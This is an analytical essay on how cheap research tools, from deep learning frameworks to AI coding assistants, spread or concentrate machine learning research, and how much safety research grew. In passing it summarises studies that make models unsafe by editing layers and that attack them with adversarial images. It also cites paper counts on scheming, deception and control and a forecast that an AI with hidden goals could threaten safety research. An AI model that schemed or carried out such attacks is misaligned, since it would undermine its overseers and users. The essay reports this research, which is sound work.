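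Equally accomplished researchers were about as likely to order CRISPR tools wherever they worked. But those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where scientists first made CRISPR work in mammalian cells, were more likely to publish work on such cells. Zyontz (2019) concludes in her doctoral work, *Making the cut*, that access to a complex new tool does not automatically bring the ability to use it. Researchers also needed practical know-how, which was scarce but which people in Cambridge could pick up from colleagues. Zyontz also found that CRISPR experts from outside a field joined teams studying difficult diseases more often than teams studying easy ones, which tended to learn the method themselves.

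### When cheap tools spread research and when they concentrate it

A cheap tool spreads research when it supplies the main thing newcomers lacked and many people already have whatever else the work requires. The Kinect, the mice and the satellite images all came close to meeting both conditions. Research could spread without established researchers losing out. Those who worked on motion sensing published more after the Kinect than before, but they gained less than newcomers because they already had much of what it provided.

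A cheap tool concentrates research when the other inputs are scarce and the groups that have them can use the tool on a larger scale. How long the concentration lasts depends on the input. Know-how spreads as people publish instructions and train students, so an advantage like Cambridge's can fade. Computing power does not spread this way, because two groups cannot use the same GPU for different jobs at the same time.

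Research can also spread across departments while becoming more concentrated among individual scientists. In *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2013) counted evolutionary biology papers from 1980 to 2000, weighting them by citations. The share from the top 20% of departments fell from about 75% to 60%, while the share from the top 20% of individual scientists rose from 70% to 80%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that leading scientists gained more opportunities to work with people far away, but this explanation is a theoretical model, and many other things changed in those two decades. Still, the figures show why one measure is not enough to judge who gained. A tool could help small universities catch up with large ones while most of the credit went to a few well-known people who worked with both.

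### The rule applied to machine learning tools

Deep learning frameworks, like the Kinect, replaced a skill that few people had. The people who gained the most had a good idea and a suitable GPU but couldn't write GPU code. Frameworks helped much less with unusual designs that the GPU libraries supported badly, such as capsule networks, where m was close to 1. Once coding took less time, data and computing power became a larger part of what limited experiments, so organisations with plenty of both could run many more of them. This fits Rock's finding about TensorFlow.

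Free notebooks spread research more evenly than the other tools. For a laboratory with better GPUs of its own, m is 1 and the formula gives no speed-up. For someone without a GPU, a notebook makes the first experiment possible. The usage limits apply to everyone, so a wealthy user can't do much more with a free notebook than a poor one can. The limits keep the tool from concentrating research, but also restrict its users to small projects.

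Renting GPUs removes the need to own them, but it takes money. With a large enough grant, the university group in the example could rent GPUs to avoid the 40-week queue and become nearly as fast as the company group. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no budget for cloud computing, so rental did not remove their bottleneck. Rental also has no allowance that limits rich customers, and the largest AI developers rent tens of thousands of GPUs. It is therefore unsurprising that research still became concentrated in large companies and top universities after 2012, as Ahmed and Wahed found. Frameworks and rental also made each other more useful, since frameworks supplied much of the specialised code that the first rental customers had lacked.

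Model hubs are most like the repositories that supplied engineered mice, because they hand out finished copies of something that was expensive to make. They most helped people who could never have pre-trained a model themselves, which is consistent with Habibi's uncertain estimates for LLaMA. A student who fine-tunes a small model mainly needs a good question and suitable data, but a university that wants to fine-tune one of the largest still needs the hardware.

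## How much of the gain reached AI safety research?

Since 2019, safety research has grown far faster than the rest of machine learning at the field's main conferences, although most of the papers added there are on other topics. Shared infrastructure helped, mainly through open-weight models, which outside researchers need to study a language model's internals. But frameworks and free notebooks had been available for years before safety papers became common, so shared tools are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

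### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. It used a language model to sort them into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Safety here means work on the most advanced AI systems and on models that do not behave as their developers intend. The language model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was.

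| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the 8.3% is still comparable with earlier years, but the totals are not.

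Most of the gain went to topics other than AI safety. Between 2019 and 2025, the annual number of accepted papers rose by 9,548, and safety papers made up 735 of that increase, or about 8%. But safety papers increased about 83-fold, while all other papers increased a little over fourfold, which raised safety's share from 0.3% to 6.1%.

The 83-fold increase starts from only nine papers in 2019, so a handful of misclassified papers that year would change it a lot. The rise in share is much less sensitive to such errors. Safety would have had the same share in 2019 as in 2025 only if there had been 164 safety papers in 2019 and the language model had missed 155 of them. Safety papers also clearly grew faster than other papers from 2022 to 2025, increasing more than 15-fold while other papers increased 2.3-fold.

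About nine-tenths of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. TensorFlow had been free since 2015, but in 2022 safety still made up only 1% of accepted papers.

### What the counts include

A second count, in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar trend. Across its ten conferences, safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This only partly confirms the first count, because about 59% of the second count's papers come from the same three conferences and both counts relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which may make the same mistakes. However, *Whose Safety?* checked its labels against a Google model's, and they matched on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics.

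The two counts agree less well on what kind of safety research people do.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
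| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards (such as filters for harmful requests) | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misbehaving model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| All safety papers, including smaller subfields | 2,328 | 2,182 |

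The second count is stricter because it drops any paper in which safety is only a side issue. That rule removed almost a third of its candidates. The second count also ends a year earlier, which explains part of the gap in newer subjects such as dangerous capabilities.

Both counts include very few papers on the scenarios that most worry people who fear an AI catastrophe. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 101 papers in the first count and 28 in the second. Much of this work appears outside conferences, so the shortage is probably less severe than these numbers suggest. Even so, most of the growth in "safety research" has been in interpretability, alignment training and attacks on chatbots.

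Broader definitions give much larger totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a model to find anything commonly linked to AI safety or security in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 20 times the conference total but only about 2% of AI research. The share is low because the database also includes AI research published outside the main conferences.

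*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. It found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords and another 609 with both kinds. Depending on the classification scheme, a paper on explaining a medical model's decisions could count as safety, reliability or ethics.

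### Researchers and company publications

Counts of people show much slower growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimates their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. It puts the total at about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 people worked on governance, policy and advocacy.

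Over those three years the number of safety researchers doubled, while the number of conference papers on safety rose more than 15-fold. Most of the new papers probably came from people the headcount omits, such as a language-processing professor who has begun to study how users trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers, since it is unlikely that each researcher became eight times as productive.

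The headcount is also probably too low for the organisations it lists. It counts 40 safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but a commenter on the post thinks DeepMind had more than 40. Another commenter points out that each new version of the analysis has raised the figures for past years. If the 2025 figure is too low by a similar margin, the real number is between 900 and 1,200.

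A third commenter estimates that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for safety researchers in the post's fitted trend. If both rates are right, safety is falling behind capabilities in number of researchers, even though it is gaining in papers. But the 21% is probably an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that each organisation has had its present number of safety researchers since it was founded. It counts 30 at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example, and inflated early figures make later growth look slower.

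*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers were about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

The fall at Anthropic may reflect what the company chose to announce. It had more products to write about by 2025, and its safety team could have kept the same share of staff while its blog carried more news on other topics. DeepMind's index also differs from a company blog, which leaves out most routine papers. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* acknowledges that counting papers does not measure their quality. The company data are therefore too weak to show whether the laboratories shifted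 effort towards safety or away from it.

### How interpretability came to depend on shared tools

Infrastructure's contribution is easiest to trace in interpretability, the largest subfield in both counts. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Interpretability researchers record these numbers, change some of them and see how the output changes. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on closed models, because the companies that sell access return only the text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words.

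*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why language models miscount the letters in a word, is typical of how researchers now combine shared tools. It used twelve models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, all downloaded from Hugging Face, and a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. The software was TransformerLens, a free library that gives researchers access to a model's internal values, and none of the equipment was specific to the project.

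TransformerLens presents every model in the same way, which makes experiments easy to repeat on several models. But as Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp*, somebody has to rewrite each new type of model to fit, and the rewritten version can give slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight, a rival library, works on the original model and so reproduces its behaviour exactly, but users have to learn how each model names its parts. Dumas' library adds a common set of names on top of NNsight.

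Companies have also released ready-made tools for specific models. The best known are collections of sparse autoencoders, which help people interpret a model's internal numbers. After each layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B holds 4,096 numbers for each piece of text, hardly any of which means anything alone. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of about 64,000 patterns, called features, and approximates the 4,096 numbers as a combination of at most 100 features. Because so few are active at once, a researcher can collect the texts that trigger a given feature and often work out what it represents.

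Researchers can also use a feature to change what the model does:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and α sets how much to strengthen the feature, or weaken it if α is negative. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describe a model that slipped into Chinese while answering in English. They found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared.

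These dictionaries are expensive to make because each layer of each model needs its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the company's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion weights. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total, over 140 times as many as the student's chatbot has. The company released the results for free. It reports that researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination, find information a model was withholding and train safer models.

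Gemma Scope has had several successors and rivals. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares collections of sparse autoencoders for Meta's, Google's and Alibaba's models and adds one for the Qwen3 chat models. Its developers trained the new collection on public text, so others can repeat the work, whereas Google and Alibaba used private data.

Product developers also use interpretability tools. The Qwen team presents its tool as a way to improve models and has used it to reduce endless repetition in model output and to judge whether two tests measure the same skills. A paper that uses the same features to detect toxic text would probably count as safety research.

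### Studies that closed models would have ruled out

Miller and colleagues studied roughly 250 papers whose research required a model's weights, and 27% of them examined a model's internals. Three of the papers they describe bear directly on safety.

In one study, researchers changed individual layers of a model and compared its answers before and after. A small edit to a particular layer could make the model give unsafe answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. People who adapt a model for an innocent reason may make it unsafe in the same way.

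Researchers in Singapore instead made models harder to trick. They identified a few layers in Llama-2 and Mistral models that were critical to refusing dangerous requests, and edited those layers. The edited models resisted the attacks and still answered ordinary questions well.

In the third study, researchers attacked a model with images that forced it to produce output of their choice, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Such attacks use the gradients that frameworks compute for training, but adjust the image instead of the weights. Computing these gradients requires access to the weights.

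The online services some companies offer for fine-tuning their closed models would not have been enough for these studies. OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 MB of training data, reported only a few measures of how well training was going, and did not show users which parts of the model had changed.

### The limits of studying open models

Researchers who have a model's weights still need hardware to run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since LLaMA's release in February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a standard test of general knowledge. Better open models were available, but they were larger and harder to run. The NNsight developers therefore built a shared service that runs very large models for other researchers.

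The same limit applied in 2026. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) needed open-weight models because it studied their internal representations. Its researchers used the largest model in each family that would run on one A100, the biggest GPU they had, which limited them to models of at most 27 billion weights. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Models that fit on an academic's GPU are further behind.

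Results from open models may also not hold for closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared eleven open and closed models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much that leaning changed. This shows which sentences a model relied on, and it works on closed models that provide the probabilities of their answers.

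The measure of agreement was r², which is 1 if one model's results perfectly predict another's and 0 if they don't help predict them. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median r² was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effect of removing a sentence. The two models often agreed on the answer but relied on different evidence. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right, so this gap somewhat overstates the difference.

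Chlenski and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-5 family because the companies do not provide the models' probabilities. If the weak agreement extends to those models, finding out how an open model decides to refuse a request gives outsiders only tentative evidence about the products most people use. Researchers inside the companies do not have this problem.

### What else could explain the rise?

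Ethics research is a rough test of how much general tools contributed to the growth of safety research, because ethics researchers could use the same frameworks, notebooks and rented GPUs. In the ten-conference count, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety's share grew about 13-fold. Tools available to both groups cannot alone explain this difference.

Open-weight models may have helped safety research more than ethics research, since safety research uses them more. About 38% of safety papers in the same count analysed a model's internals, compared with 2% of ethics papers. This difference is consistent with the rule that a tool helps most where its absence was holding up the work, but it could also be because safety attracted money and attention that ethics did not.

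A simple calculation puts a rough limit on the role of open weights. If 38% of the 744 safety papers in 2025 needed a model's weights, and none of that 38% would have existed without open models, safety's share that year would have been 3.9% instead of 6.1%. If every alignment training paper had disappeared as well, the share would have been about 2.8%, still more than eight times the 2019 figure. The true loss would have been smaller, since company researchers have their own models and others could have trained small ones. The calculation leaves out any ideas that later papers borrowed from the missing ones, but it suggests that something besides open weights drove much of the increase.

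ChatGPT is the strongest candidate explanation. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and safety's share of conference papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. A chatbot with millions of users gave researchers an obvious system to attack, defend and worry about. *Whose Safety?* also finds that safety research moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models, and much of this newer work needs only a model that answers questions. But Meta released LLaMA three months after ChatGPT, so the timing fits both explanations, and each release probably increased the effect of the other.

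Safety funding appears to have paid directly for only a small part of the growth. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of the field, is acknowledged in 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available. The next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, is acknowledged in 10. Acknowledgements do not capture the indirect effects grants can have, such as training people who later find other jobs or making a subject respectable enough for a doctoral student to choose.

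Changes in labelling account for some of the rise, and nobody has measured how much. Both conference counts reserve the safety class for advanced systems and put work on the robustness and explanation of narrower models under reliability. As the field moved to language models, papers would therefore have shifted from reliability to safety even if researchers' interests had not changed. For example, a researcher who tricked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 may have done much the same work, but only the later paper would count as safety.

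*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, originally a safety technique, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became standard practice. A count of safety research that includes these preprints will show faster growth than one that excludes them as ordinary machine learning.

The stricter count excludes papers in which safety was a side issue, and the trend still rose. This rules out one version of the labelling explanation, in which authors had merely begun to mention safety in passing. But it is difficult to judge how central safety is to a paper. *Whose Safety?* used two language models for this step, and they agreed on 85% of papers, though much of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

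### Who writes the safety papers?

Most safety papers no longer come from the organisations usually associated with AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full texts of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search probably missed about a tenth of the connections, too few to change the result much.

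Output from the organisations on the list grew quickly too, from about 0.2% of all accepted conference papers in 2019 to about 1.3% in 2026, but output from researchers outside the list grew much faster.

Some of the 150 papers also come from organisations that are not devoted to safety, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most safety papers over the whole period (48), followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is too high, because the classifier credited it with some papers that its members had only helped to write.

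Carnegie Mellon University published 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety* data, which use the broad definition. Tsinghua University in Beijing published 588, Google 363 and Microsoft 326. All four are also major centres of capabilities research.

This makes it hard to say who belongs to the "cautious part of the field." The term could mean people whose job is to reduce the risks of AI, a group of perhaps a thousand who write a small minority of safety papers. It could also mean everyone who publishes on safety. That group is several times larger and spread across ordinary university departments and technology companies, where the same person may publish on safety one year and on faster training the next.

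## Is an AI research assistant the same kind of tool?

Most AI research assistants in use today are coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code, run it, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours without help. Almost anyone can use one, much as anyone could download TensorFlow. But assistants cost more the more people use them, they replace a wider range of work than the older tools did, and the companies that sell the best ones also do AI research.

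### Assistants and the four older tools

| Tool | Price | Work it replaces | Can users own and modify it? | Does the supplier compete with its users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Free | Deriving gradients, writing GPU code | Yes | Google and Meta do, but they released much the same software their own researchers used |
| Free notebook | Free, with limits | Buying a first GPU | No | Google does, but old GPUs give away little |
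| Rented GPU | Hourly | Buying GPUs | No, but users can run what they like | The largest clouds do |
| Model hub | Free | Pre-training | Yes | Often, so developers hold back their strongest models |
| AI assistant | Rises with use | Coding, running experiments, some judgement | Only open-weight models | The leading suppliers do |

An assistant's cost rises with use because its model runs on GPUs. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) warn that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens. They cite a Fortune report that the heaviest user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

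Ordinary research use is much cheaper. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which each research agent cost about $22 an hour, including the models it trained. At that rate, a student would pay $176 for one agent for an eight-hour day, and a company could run a thousand agents around the clock for a month for about $16 million. A rich laboratory can buy far more of an assistant's time than a poor one can, which is not the case with a free notebook.

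The older tools each replaced one kind of chore. AI assistants now do much of the coding and can run experiments, but they are weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, tests both skills. For execution, Anthropic gives models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed it up without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

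To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the test is better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

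Google could not have taken TensorFlow away from people who had downloaded it. Users can likewise own an open-weight assistant, but the best models are closed, and a supplier or employer can withdraw access to them. In spring 2026 Microsoft announced that it would end most of its engineers' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in about a month, and told them to move to Copilot CLI, a rival agent from its subsidiary GitHub.

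Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers also use their best models internally before release. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would go further and keep such models to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 10 expected companies to keep them internal, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

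The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned that serving customers takes computing power that a company could use for its own research. But ten pointed out that companies need revenue and investors, so they can't afford to hold back a good product for long. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the numbers are a weak guide to opinion in the field, but the reasons are useful. The two main reasons for secrecy applied less strongly to TensorFlow, because a copy of a framework uses none of its developer's computing power and did not do a rival's research for it.

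### How much assistants speed up programming

The best-designed experiments on AI and programming used tools that are now out of date. In two trials, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had experienced open-source developers list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The early 2025 trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

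METR started the follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including coding agents. For the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect.

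METR thinks the follow-up trial underestimates the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. As assistants improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without one, so this kind of trial is becoming less informative.

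Murphy-Hill and colleagues used records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. They estimate that between January and April 2026, engineers who adopted the coding agents Claude Code or Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a shared project) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months, so it probably wasn't just initial enthusiasm. The engineers already had older AI coding tools, so the 24% is the extra gain from agents. But engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more valuable software.

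Copilot CLI spread through colleagues. The odds that an engineer would try it in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had just used it as they were if none had. Some of this may be because teams that work on similar things find the same tools useful. If research groups behave the same way, large teams will adopt assistants sooner than people who work alone.

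*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, analyzes public code contributions from around the world. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The gains went to experienced developers, who also moved more readily into new kinds of software, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. Yet O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *More code, less validation*, surveyed 868 scientists who program and found that adoption was highest among students and less experienced programmers. An experienced programmer can spot a bad suggestion quickly, so experience seems to complement coding assistants, as local know-how complemented CRISPR.

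Few scientists had visibly adopted coding agents by early 2026. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* summarises a study of 15,933 publishing scientists with active GitHub accounts, of whom 331, or 2.1%, had made code changes with Claude Code by February. The study could detect only public changes that carried Claude Code's default label, so the true share was higher.

Surveys give much larger speed-ups than experiments. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two measures differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive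 chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but the chart may add little to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

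### Which scientists publish more

Studies of scientists' papers are much larger, but they mostly measure help with writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on versions of them that an OpenAI model had rewritten, then used it to find each author's first AI-assisted paper. After that paper, authors produced more preprints than similar authors who had not adopted AI: 36% more in an archive for mathematics, physics and computing, 53% more in one for biology and 60% more in one for social science.

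The gains varied with language background, which Kusumegi and colleagues inferred from names and institutions. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, depending on the archive. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, found a similar pattern in peer-reviewed journals. They followed 107,418 economists, psychologists and other social scientists from 2019 to 2025 and classed people as AI-assisted if words typical of AI became more common in their titles and abstracts. These researchers published 19% more than matched colleagues in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Early-career researchers and people in countries whose languages are far from English gained most. The journals were about as prestigious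 as before, so the extra papers were not just ones that good journals would reject.

Neither study proves that AI caused the whole increase. Authors who adopt a new tool may already be entering a productive period, and a detector has more chances to flag someone who writes more papers. Those two effects don't explain the pattern across countries as easily. Writing in English had held these researchers back, so an assistant that writes fluent English helped them catch up.

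These findings provide little evidence about AI research itself. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields to avoid confusing the effect of the tool with those fields' rapid growth. Machine learning papers also depend more on code and computing power than most social science does, so help with writing fluent English probably removes a smaller part of the work.

### What happens inside AI companies

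The researchers with the most access to assistants work at the companies that make them. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic considers both the eightfold and fourfold figures too high as measures of productivity.

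Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work does not change, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

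The estimated gain changes more if the new code is worse or wordier than the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, code output adjusted for wordiness rose by a factor of about 4.4. After also allowing for larger speed-ups on unimportant code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. He settles on about 2.5 times for researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

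A company whose researchers do 2.5 times as much does not progress 2.5 times as fast, because its experiments still need computing power. Kwa uses another researcher's suggestion that progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. On that formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress 1.8 times as fast. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company judged that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

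Assistants have kept improving since then. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI's GPT-6, released in September, still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Researchers at AI companies had also expected computing power to be the main limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading companies. They imagined that each colleague had 30 AI copies that could think 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much labour. They estimated that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run. They expected small experiments to speed up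 most, since most of the time these take is spent writing code. But some methods work only in large models, so many small experiments can't always replace a large one.

### Wehner's forecast for safety and capabilities

Apart from the answers of METR's own staff, none of this evidence separates safety researchers from capabilities researchers. Jan Wehner has forecast the order in which areas of machine learning research will progress ten times as fast as they do today because of AI. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier or harder to speed up, then weighted the factors by importance and added up the scores.

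| Factor | Field it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | Capabilities | Experiments more often produce a clear score |
| Engineering or insight | Capabilities | More of the work is engineering |
| Available data | Capabilities | Less public data exists on how people do safety research |
| Economic incentive | Capabilities | Companies profit more from better products |
| Risk of scheming | Capabilities | An AI with hidden goals of its own would threaten safety research most |
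| Length of tasks | Neither | Wehner rates the two fields about equal |
| Need for computing power | Safety | Capabilities experiments wait longer for GPUs |

Wehner concludes that most capabilities areas will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. The exception is the search for better pre-training algorithms, which needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less. He expects the earliest gains in training efficiency and in agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Within safety, he puts control and dangerous-capability evaluations first because they involve more engineering, and alignment theory last because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to check.

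Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. For example, with invented scores, one area might get 9 for feedback and 3 for computing needs, and another 4 and 8. If feedback counts double, the first area scores higher, 21 to 16. If computing counts double, it scores lower, 15 to 20. Wehner is also unsure of the scores, which are his own judgements. He leaves out how easily people can divide up the work, where humans will remain the bottleneck, and the chance that researchers will move between areas. A more capable model might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter little.

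One commenter objected that Wehner's forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity. The transformer (the design behind today's language models) and OpenAI's early experiments with much larger models opened up new directions, and neither was routine engineering. Wehner replied that he was not confident on this point and that his forecast would be less relevant if the next big advance came from a new kind of system.

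Anthropic's answer to a similar objection supports Wehner. The company argues that such ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. Anthropic has an interest in this view, but capabilities researchers can gain a lot from assistants that cannot invent the next transformer.

Unlike the other factors, the economic one concerns who will build the tools. A company might choose not to automate an area of safety research even if doing so were easy, so money or regulation could change this part of the forecast. The computing factor has some independent support, since the five researchers in Forethought's interviews named computing power as the main limit on capabilities research. Much interpretability research runs on a single GPU, so coding takes up a larger part of the work.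 By the bottleneck formula, this kind of safety research could gain more from an assistant than a large pre-training project would.

### What safety researchers report

The answer depends on the experiment. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher expected that 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, could make his project three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. His team was testing more than 20 variations of a method on toy models. Most of the work was running many settings, looking at the measurements and running more, which agents could do while he reviewed the best results.

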